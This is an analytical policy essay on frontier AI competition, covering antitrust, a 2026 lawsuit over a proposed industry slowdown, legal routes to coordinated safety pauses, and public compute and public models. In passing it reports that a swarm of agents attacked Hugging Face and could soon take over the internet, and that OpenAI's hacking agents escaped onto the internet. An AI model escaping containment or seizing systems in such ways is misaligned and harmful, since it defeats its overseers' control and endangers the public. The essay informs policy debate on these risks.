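Scientific research is a closer match for the racing models. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) studied biologists competing to be first to publish a protein's structure. The most promising proteins attracted more competition, and scientists finished those projects faster but did lower-quality work. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

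Competition seems to help when buyers care about safety and can judge it, and to do harm when outsiders bear the damage or being first brings a large reward. The last two conditions both apply to frontier AI. None of these studies measures catastrophes, but they make the racing models more credible than the hope that customers will demand enough safety to protect everyone else.

### Which antitrust actions add racers?

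Antitrust actions differ in whether they increase the number of frontier developers or only weaken a company's control over compute, money and customers.

| Action | Likely effect on the number of frontier developers | Likely effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| Block a merger between two of them | Keeps it from falling | Prevents a larger company from forming |
| Limit a cloud company's rights over a lab it funds | Little change | Makes the lab more independent |
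| Make it easier for customers to switch | Little change at first | Makes an early lead less valuable |
| Require cloud companies to rent compute to any developer | May rise | Weakens the cloud companies |
| Bar cloud companies from making models | No change if they spin off their labs, a fall if they close them | Separates compute from models |
| Stop chip designers from investing in developers | May fall | Makes developers less dependent on their suppliers |

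The two aims conflict most clearly when regulators block a merger between frontier developers. Blocking the merger preserves a check on corporate power, but in most of the racing models it also keeps an extra competitor in a dangerous race.

A duty to rent out compute is the measure most likely to bring more companies into the AI race. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, finds that the market for models is less concentrated than the market for cloud computing. The duty could therefore help smaller developers that have the skill to train a frontier model but lack the chips. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by exempting the largest training runs from the duty, or by requiring developers to meet safety conditions before they can rent.

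Structural separation is less likely to add competitors to the AI race than people tend to think. If cloud companies could not make models, Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its AI lab. SpaceX might face the same choice, since it owns xAI and rents computers to Anthropic. An independent DeepMind would replace Google as a competitor, probably with less money. A ban on investments by chip designers could also slow OpenAI, which in 2025 announced a partnership under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion. Slower progress would leave more time for safety research, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results suggest that a lab with less money might also cut its safety work.

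Limiting investors' rights and making it easier for customers to switch providers are the most promising measures for both aims, because they weaken large companies without directly creating new frontier developers. With easier switching, a developer that paused for more tests could lose customers faster, but it could also win them back more easily once the tests were finished.

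## May competing AI companies agree to slow down?

If competition pushes AI companies to cut corners on safety, they could agree to slow down together. But cartels also agree to hold back products, and American antitrust law punishes such agreements severely. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

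### From an essay to a lawsuit

By late June 2026, Anthropic's in-house institute had published an essay on AI systems that could design and build their own successors. Anthropic expected it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the offer was conditional because if one company stops alone, another takes the lead and little else changes. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to pause training for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

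Anthropic therefore wanted a pause to cover several well-funded labs in more than one country, with each lab able to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

In July, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026).

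On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for this partly because AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, as it increasingly helps to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also convinced him that, within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He thinks even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

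Under Amodei's plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult. He wanted the US government to mediate, or at least enable, the discussions and to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some of them.

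Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. On September 14, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

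### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The subscribers, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in California three days later. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would give customers less for their money. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026), they say most of the coordination happened on the day Amodei published his essay. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and are seeking triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

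The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Stan reports that their evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer that the other companies publicly accepted. They also argue that the waiver request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

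The case would be weak if the companies had only praised the same idea. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to present facts suggesting an agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more, but a lot depends on what the companies were working on, since several weeks of comparing safety tests would not prove an agreement about speed.

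The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, which means estimating how good the products would otherwise have become. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that OpenAI announced a large set of new products on September 29. The announcement doesn't settle whether the plaintiffs lost anything, because a company can release many products while developing its next model more slowly.

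A judge would have to approve the class before the four could represent other subscribers. No ruling in the case seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade in the literal sense, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, so once a plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the court will not consider any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output.

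A coordinated pause is formally an agreement to restrict output. If a court applied the per se rule, the companies could not defend the pause by arguing that it had prevented a disaster.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that an agreement made the service worth 10% less for a year. The subscribers would have lost $480 million, and the companies would owe them $1.44 billion. A company's lawyers might advise against the agreement even if they expected to win, because the case could take years.

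### Why a safety defense may fail

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court reviewed limits that the NCAA, the body that runs American college sports, had set on how many football games its members could televise. The Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because colleges cannot offer football games at all unless they agree on some rules, such as the size of the field. It still ruled against the NCAA under that standard.

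AI companies would struggle to use this exception, since each can build and sell a model without agreeing on anything with its competitors. Another part of the decision might help them more: courts may also decline to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*), and no court has much experience with agreements to pause AI.

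Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to justify an agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competitive bidding. It argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

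The engineers' argument is uncomfortably close to the one behind the racing models. Felstead suggests that courts might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. But harm to outsiders does not clearly distinguish AI from engineering, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

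The companies might do better to stress how limited their agreement was. The engineers banned competitive bidding on simple and complicated projects alike, whether or not anyone had found a danger. AI companies could agree that they would stop only after a particular model failed a particular test.

### Four ways to arrange a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed this kind of limited agreement in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Suppose a test shows that one company's new model can help someone plan a biological attack. The company stops training that model, holds back similar ones and tells the other developers, who pause their own work on similar models. Researchers then study the danger and add safeguards. Work resumes only when the models meet safety thresholds.

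Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The table ranks them from the least to the most legally risky, following Felstead's analysis.

| Version | What makes companies pause | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, if there is no hidden understanding |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor, which tells every company when to pause | Substantial, but the companies could argue for the rule of reason |
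| Pausing agreement | A contract among the companies | Highest, and possibly illegal per se |

The independent auditor helps because it runs the tests and the companies have no discretion over the results. However, one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among competitors.

An older promise in OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. If a careful, "value-aligned" project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the other company would presumably have to agree to the help. That could turn a lawful decision into an unlawful agreement. The charter's conditions are so vague that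 the promise may never take effect.

Most other kinds of safety cooperation carry much less legal risk. Felstead thinks that joint testing and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, as long as the companies don't exchange release dates or pricing plans. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though only models they had already released. So antitrust law conflicts with safety mostly over agreements to slow down, although fear of a lawsuit may discourage other kinds of cooperation too.

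### The better the pact, the stronger the evidence

Felstead identifies a bind. The commitments that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

A company that stops work has to be confident that its competitors have stopped too, so it will want a written trigger, a duty to notify the others, inspections and a penalty for cheating. In court, the trigger would establish the terms of the agreement, and the notices would show that the competitors had acted on them together. The inspection reports would show how much work they had stopped, and the penalty would show that they considered the agreement binding. A vague understanding would leave less evidence, but a company that distrusted its competitors would have little reason to honor it.

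Amodei and Altman discussed the slowdown in public, where employees, customers and officials could judge it, and their statements became the main evidence in *Buist*. If the suit succeeds, executives may also become less willing to discuss safety in public, even though laws such as SB 53 are meant to increase disclosure.

### Guidance and letters

The antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the FTC, could reduce the uncertainty by explaining how they would treat safety agreements. In December 2024, they withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors as outdated. On February 23, 2026, they asked for public comments on whether to issue new ones. A former FTC general counsel, writing for the Mercatus Center, called the inquiry timely, and several other commenters asked for protection for cooperation on AI safety.

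If the agencies brought back the old guidelines, they would need to add a specific rule for safety pauses. The old guidelines offered "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume a collaboration lawful, but only if its members had no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three independent efforts could compete with theirs. An agreement among all the leading labs would not qualify, because it would leave no comparable competitors outside it. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, but he has also questioned the sincerity of AI companies that want an antitrust exemption, so it's hard to predict what he would support.

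A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan. The department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to answer. Felstead suspects that labs have avoided asking partly because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. Even a favorable reply describes only the department's present intentions, which could change.

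Both methods are quick and need no new law, but neither stops private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, so a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented *Buist*.

Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect the companies from antitrust liability either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu describes it as a one-page commitment to self-regulation, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord is less risky than an agreement to slow down, but the president's support would not shield the companies if they went further.

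### A waiver from Congress

Congress could give much firmer protection, as it has for other kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss. In the example of the 20 million subscribers, that would cut damages from $1.44 billion to $480 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

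Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance that help to prevent "frontier model risk". It would clearly let a developer warn competitors that a model had failed a test. It is less certain that it would let them all agree to stop, because a promise to stop is not information and may not count as assistance.

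The president may already have the power to protect an agreement to slow down. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defense with the president's approval, and may give them a defense against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions this as a subject for further study. Even if Section 708 covers a slowdown, the president would have to support it.

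The current administration does not seem to support the exemption that AI companies have sought from Congress and federal regulators. It dismissed the exemption as "moat-digging" against competitors.

Whether a pact to slow down would shield the leading companies from competition depends on whom it binds. If it bound only its members, outsiders would have time to catch up. Anthropic worries about this because the developers that catch up may be the least careful. But if the members could also slow down newcomers or decide who may join, the pact could protect the leaders' position for years.

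Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Law360 describes the companies' request as a broad exemption from antitrust liability. The administration would be right to refuse a broad exemption, because it might cover conversations about prices, customers or computing contracts that have nothing to do with safety.

Hanley and Rao would instead hold structured safety talks without an exemption "until real leadership arrives in Washington". This seems reasonable for joint testing and warnings, much of which is probably lawful already. Talks without an exemption seem less likely to produce a binding limit on speed, because the binding promise creates most of the legal risk.

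### A law instead of an agreement

If a law required every developer to stop when its model crossed a danger threshold, the companies would not need to agree with each other, and obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution. Inspections and penalties would also be part of the government's enforcement of a public rule instead of evidence of a private deal.

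Companies can campaign together for such a law without a waiver. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the companies want a law that would hurt their competitors.

By November, Amodei was proposing a law, outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and slow progress at the frontier. He still considers a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has meanwhile taken some first steps toward these principles on its own, which involves little antitrust risk because there is no agreement with competitors.

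A law would also limit corporate power more than a pact would, since elected officials would make the rules and the companies could not change them in private. But Congress may not act soon, and an American law would not directly bind a lab in China. Officials would also have to choose the danger threshold, which can quickly become outdated, as SB 53's compute threshold has shown. A stricter law could require permission before training begins, which would amount to licensing.

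### What would separate a safety pact from a cartel?

An agreement between AI companies to slow down can reduce a real danger and still make the companies richer. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to avoid losing customers to each other. If they agree to cut this to $5 billion, neither falls behind, their customers have no better alternative, and each company saves $5 billion. The savings would be the same whether the companies feared a catastrophe or only wanted higher profits, so courts and officials need ways to judge the agreement without guessing the companies' motives.

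Felstead's proposals supply several conditions, including specific triggers, independent and objective tests, time limits and outside review. With some additions to deal with profits and newcomers, a lawful pact might have to meet these conditions:

- **A specific danger.** The companies pause only when a model fails a published test for a serious risk, and only work that could create the same risk.
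- **An independent decision.** An outside body runs the tests and decides when the pause starts and ends. It keeps each company's release plans and research secret from the others.
- **An automatic end.** The pause expires on a set date unless the outside body finds that the danger remains.
- **Equal terms.** Any developer can join, and the members cannot use the pact to deny outsiders chips, data or customers.
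- **No agreement on business terms.** The companies keep competing on price and service for their existing products, and spend what they save on making the paused models safe.
- **Government supervision.** Antitrust officials can see the records and ask a court to stop any conduct that goes beyond safety.

Meeting these conditions would not make a pact lawful today, because a court could still apply the per se rule. The conditions would be more useful as the terms of a statutory exemption, which a company would lose if it broke them.

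A general limit on the pace of progress, like the one Amodei suggested in September, would be harder to fit within these conditions than a pause after a failed test. It would apply even when nobody had found a specific danger, and it would have no obvious end. The companies would also have to compare how fast they were improving, which is some of the most commercially sensitive information they have. There may still be a good safety case for such a limit, but the companies that stand to profit from it should not set it.

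## Could public AI be a counterweight to private labs?

Antitrust law and safety pacts act on existing companies. Governments could also provide public AI, meaning compute, data or models that the public pays for and governs, and that people can use alongside private ones. Supporters hope it would make everyone less dependent on a few companies and let people with no stake in launching a model study its dangers.

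### Four things called public AI

People use the term "public AI" for projects that have little in common. The most modest kind gives researchers free or cheap time on computers that a private company may own. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads, began largely this way. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls the NAIRR pilot "outsourced provision".

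When a public body owns a data center, it decides who may use the machines. The California statute for the planned CalCompute cluster, as published by CounselStack, requires a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it.

A government can also pay for training a model, as Switzerland did with Apertus, which anyone can download. But a downloaded model is of little use to someone without the chips and engineers to run it. A public service would run the model for everyone, much as OpenAI runs ChatGPT. Tan and colleagues argue that public funding has to cover this too, because grants sometimes pay for training a model but rarely for running it.

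### How a public option sets a floor

The case for a public AI service borrows the idea of a "public option" from health care, where it means a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. Schneier argues in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* that public models would set a baseline of price, quality and ethics for companies to match or exceed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a private assistant is worth $35 a month to a user and has no close competitor, so the company can charge her almost $35. The government then offers a simpler assistant for $8 that is worth $20 to her. Using it would leave her $12 better off, so to keep her as a customer, the company has to offer her at least the same benefit by charging no more than $23. She saves money even if she never uses the public assistant. But if the public assistant were worth only $6 to her, she wouldn't pay $8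 for it, and the company could keep charging almost $35.

Open-weight models from private companies already put some of this pressure on prices. A public option would mainly add permanence, because a company like Meta can stop releasing its models or tighten the license whenever it likes, as Tan and colleagues point out.

The floor does much less to reduce catastrophic risk, because customers mostly pay to protect themselves, and lower prices could leave private developers with less money for testing.

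### What governments have built

NAIRR started as a pilot in January 2024 and had connected more than 400 research teams with computers, data and models by August 2025. It is now becoming more permanent. UC San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly run a new operations center (Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The center is supposed to widen access to computing power (Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). A separate $100 million NSF program will start with 10 regional hubs (Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). These efforts are still far from the original ambition of a full NAIRR, which a federal task force estimated in 2023 would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

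CalCompute has no chips. SB 53 created a 14-member consortium to design it, but only if the legislature funded the work, and the state budget did not include the money after a May 2026 review. Without that money, the consortium could not be appointed, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. An independent group then formed its own consortium with a state agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). Its report is due by January 1, 2027. The group, a nonprofit also called CalCompute, asked donors for about $13,700: $3,700 for language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 to rent computing power.

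California's universities have done more on their own. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026) describes a shared network of 1,044 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) on more than 20 campuses. The colleges own the equipment, and a central team runs it. The biggest technology companies each have hundreds of thousands or even millions of GPUs, according to Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure*.

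Apertus is the best example of a publicly trained model. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center released it in September 2025, as part of a research program with about 20 million Swiss francs in public funding and time on an existing supercomputer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the product of these two numbers, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of SB 53's threshold.

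Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on benchmarks, but Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, consider it far better on transparency, sustainability and respect for copyright. It shows that a public team can train a large model under stricter rules, but not that companies feel any pressure to copy those rules.

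Britain has concentrated on hardware. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that fully opened in July 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government promised its AI safety institute priority access to the machine.

These budgets look small compared with private ones. Anthropic's 2026 deal to rent xAI's data centers costs up to $15 billion a year, or about $41 million a day. The table shows how long each public budget would cover that rent.

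| Public program | Amount | Time it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's regional hubs | $100 million | 2½ days |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million (about $300 million) | A week |
| Canada's public compute strategy | C$2 billion (about US$1.4 billion) | 5 weeks |
| NAIRR, as the 2023 task force proposed it | $2.6 billion over six years | 9 weeks |

The Canadian figure comes from *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). Schneier and Sanders object that Canada treats the money as a way to attract private capital, and they want it to fund a fully open public model instead.

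Comparing spending slightly overstates the gap, because training one model takes only part of a lab's compute. If each of Isambard's chips performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for training, the machine would reach 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than that. A model trained with half as many operations would take Isambard about nine months if nobody else used it, which is slow but not absurd. But a public team would lack the thousands of earlier experiments from which Anthropic learned to train such capable models with so little compute, and Anthropic doesn't publish most of what it learned.

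### Bargaining power

A buyer with an alternative can negotiate harder. inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, which they say would cost a fraction of commercial products. The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month. At that price, $21 million would buy a year of ChatGPT for 175,000 people, less than a tenth of the community colleges' roughly two million students. Even if the colleges never finish their own network, a believable plan for one could get them a better offer.

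So far, public bodies have mostly kept buying AI from private labs. The University of California announced another deal with OpenAI in November while it was considering its own system. In June, StateScoop reports, Governor Newsom announced that state agencies would get Anthropic's Claude at half price. The discount shows that a large buyer can get good terms without a public alternative. It also gives agencies a reason to depend on a company that the state has to police under SB 53.

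Public projects can also train people who know how the technology works and don't depend on the companies for their salaries, even if the public model isn't popular or very good. In *Policy 101*, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir want governments to hire staff who can build and evaluate AI, so that they rely less on contractors. An official who has trained a large model can better judge whether a developer's explanation for a failed test makes sense.

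### The argument over Klein's proposal

In the United States, the idea got much more attention after Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, published "We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands" on May 31, 2026. Klein argued that the debate had focused on preventing harm and neglected what AI could do for the public. According to an AI-written summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), he called for a publicly controlled frontier model, subsidized compute for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, and guaranteed government purchases of AI systems that solve public problems.

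His case for datasets is the easiest to defend. AI systems that predict protein shapes depended on the Protein Data Bank, which governments have funded since the 1970s. It made the technology more useful, but it was never much of a counterweight to private labs because they used it too.

Most of the criticism has been about the model. A week after Klein's column, Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in the Washington Examiner with *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He predicted that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished, and pointed to the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website. He argued that the government would have to bid against the richest companies in history for scarce chips and engineers, and that politicians would fight over where to put the data centers and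 add conditions that raise the cost, such as union labor or American equipment.

Tan and colleagues answer this kind of objection with GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. Those projects show that public institutions can build difficult things, but no private company was competing to build a better telescope than Hubble. Apertus is a more relevant example. It shows that a public AI model can be finished, but it also supports the claim that such a model will be behind private ones by the time it is.

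Talent may be harder to obtain than chips. Some researchers receive pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a single hire could use up the entire budget of the NSF's program for regional hubs. Lockwood (2024) argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that higher salaries alone would not solve the problem, because advocates misunderstand how different working in government is from working in industry. A public lab might still attract people who dislike the race between companies or want to publish their work. It would probably attract more of them by studying AI safety than by doing the same work as OpenAI more slowly.

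A public model might also attract few users. In late May 2025, people downloaded one small version of Meta's Llama model about 6 million times a month, according to Tan and colleagues. The nonprofit EleutherAI's Pythia models had 900,000 downloads, and OLMo 2, a similar-sized model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, had 29,000. Downloads are a crude measure, and a government's model might fare differently from a nonprofit's. But the figures suggest that openness alone may not bring in users, and a public option can't hold down prices if few people would consider switching to it.

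Nighohossian's other worry is political control. Someone has to choose a public model's trusted sources and its values, and a president could pressure that person. Dividing the power to appoint the model's board would help, depending on how it is divided. Of the 14 seats on CalCompute's planned consortium, legislative leaders would fill six and the state's secretary of government operations, whom the governor appoints, would fill eight. That split is tolerable for a temporary group writing a report, but on a permanent board it would give the governor's side majority control of a model that millions of people might consult.

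The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns more broadly that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches deserve support. It is aimed mainly at plans for the state to own part of AI companies, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's. Its argument is weaker against a public option, which leaves private companies free to compete and fail. Nathan Sanders and Schneier don't reject the senator's plan outright, but they prefer a public option for a different reason. They argue that a government that owned shares in AI companies would profit from their growth and might therefore be more lenient with them.

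### The same chips

Some critics on the left worry more about who gets the money than about government power. Doudna, a new public supercomputer in Berkeley, uses Nvidia processors and Dell hardware (Kelley, 2025, *California to get new planned supercomputer*). Isambard-AI and the machine that trained Apertus also run on Nvidia chips. Public ownership therefore weakens the position of cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft but increases sales for Nvidia, which has the largest share of the chip market.

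Subsidized compute may not weaken the cloud companies if the government buys it from them. Sanders and Schneier make a similar complaint about "sovereign AI", the idea that every country needs its own AI infrastructure. They say technology companies use this idea as a sales pitch to governments, which then pay without getting control. Paying to run open models could also help large technology companies, since Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and other companies that release these models stand to benefit.

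A contract can reduce a public body's dependence on private suppliers by letting it own the equipment, see how it works and switch suppliers later, but it can't create a competitor comparable to Nvidia. California's statute goes some way toward securing such terms, because it requires the consortium's report to describe any proposed deal with a company and show that CalCompute would still own and host its platform.

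### A careful public lab would probably lose the race

The safety argument for a public frontier model is that its developers, with no investors to satisfy or subscribers to lose, could delay its release for another six months of tests. This is plausible, but public bodies have deadlines too. A minister who has spent billions on a model will want to show it to voters before the next election, and one who fears that China is ahead may want it even sooner. The US government's own large AI effort, the Genesis Mission, is not designed to allow long delays. It aims to double the productivity of the country's research and development budget, according to FedScoop (2026).

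The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a public lab could reduce the risk of disaster if it really is patient. When two teams at maximum enmity compete without knowing anyone's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50%. If a third, equally skilled team joins and behaves like the others, the chance rises to 67%. If the third team is instead a public lab that takes every precaution, and the private teams don't react, the public lab wins only about 4% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 48%.

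In this model, a public lab that races does much more harm than a careful one does good. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and a public lab might help in ways the model ignores, for example by publishing safety techniques that private labs then adopt. But making a lab public doesn't determine whether it will race or be careful, and the pressure to justify the expense makes racing more likely.

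Openness creates a further problem. Many supporters of public AI want the model to be fully open, which does little harm with Apertus because stronger models are already available to everyone. Publishing the weights of a frontier public model would bring the usual dangers of open-weight models, but keeping them secret would give the government a powerful system that outsiders couldn't inspect, which is one of the main complaints about private labs. Klein calls for public control of a frontier model, which is compatible with keeping the weights private. Schneier and Sanders propose a fully open model for Canada, so its safety depends on how capable it becomes.

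### Compute reserved for safety research

Public compute can reduce catastrophic risk without a public frontier model. Companies keep their best models at least partly closed, so outsiders can't test how changes to training affect them. Russell Wald of Stanford told Marketplace that even the best-equipped universities typically have only a few hundred advanced GPUs. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, added that companies might avoid publishing research that could lead to regulation or liability, as tobacco companies did with lung cancer.

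EleutherAI's work on biological weapons shows what independent researchers can do with modest resources. It worked with Britain's AI Security Institute and others to train 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text that could teach dangerous biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material and were not noticeably worse at other tasks. This resistance matters for open-weight models because users can usually remove their safeguards quickly. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering was not a complete defense.

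By the same rule of thumb, training one of these models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Isambard-AI could do that in about three hours, compared with a year and a half for a run of 10²⁶. A government could therefore pay for hundreds of such experiments for much less than one attempt to train a frontier model, without adding another competitor to the race. Companies would also find it harder to influence the researchers, who wouldn't need donated cloud services.

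In a November 2026 report described by StateScoop, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that CalCompute give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organizations would fund the work. Developers would therefore help pay for the research without choosing who does it. But the surcharge might not raise much. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year in fees, a 10% surcharge would bring in $5 million a year, enough for a few research teams but far too little for a large data center.

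Daniel Romo, who directs the independent consortium, supports the recommendations but told StateScoop that safety was "such a small aspect" of what communities need. He wants universities, nonprofits and local groups to have affordable AI and more say over it. These priorities conflict because a public machine can't use the same hours for a hospital's chatbot and for safety tests. Shared access probably does more to reduce dependence on companies, while reserving a share for safety does more to reduce catastrophic risk. A statute could set aside a fixed fraction of computing time for each, so that community groups and safety researchers don't have to compete for it every month.

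Researchers with public compute can study open-weight models, which the CalCompute nonprofit says aren't far behind closed ones. To examine the inner workings of a closed model, such as the latest version of Claude or ChatGPT, they would also need the developer's permission or a legal right of access. Public compute would be considerably more useful if public researchers had the kind of access that Illinois gives auditors.

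The operators would also have to control what people do with them. A project to make models safer can produce a method for making them more capable, and a limit on the size of training runs will become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year and the methods spread, a model that would take Isambard nine months to train today would take it about six weeks a year from now. So someone qualified would have to review each large project. Tests of hacking agents would need especially careful isolation, since OpenAI, with far more money and staff than any university, let its agents escape onto the internet.

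## Do copyright, data protection and labor claims slow frontier AI?

Frontier developers train their models on text, images and human feedback. Much of this material belongs to authors, describes identifiable people or comes from low-paid workers. Lawmakers gave all three groups legal rights for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, but enforcing those rights could slow AI development if it makes models more expensive to train or sell.

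Few people argue for copyright, data protection or labor claims as a safety measure. Authors mostly want payment or control over their work, privacy campaigners want to protect personal data, and unions want to protect jobs and pay. The main proposals for reducing catastrophic risk, such as Weil's liability scheme and Amodei's speed limits, don't depend on these claims. But the sums involved make it worth testing whether the claims slow frontier AI. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while a single copyright settlement cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

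A claim slows a developer only if it makes the next model unprofitable or directly delays work on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects to spend $1 billion on a model and earn $5 billion from it. A $300 million bill for licensed data would reduce its profit from $4 billion to $3.7 billion, so it would still go ahead. The bill would have to exceed $4 billion to stop the project. A court order that halted training for six months would delay the model however profitable it was.

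### Data leverage

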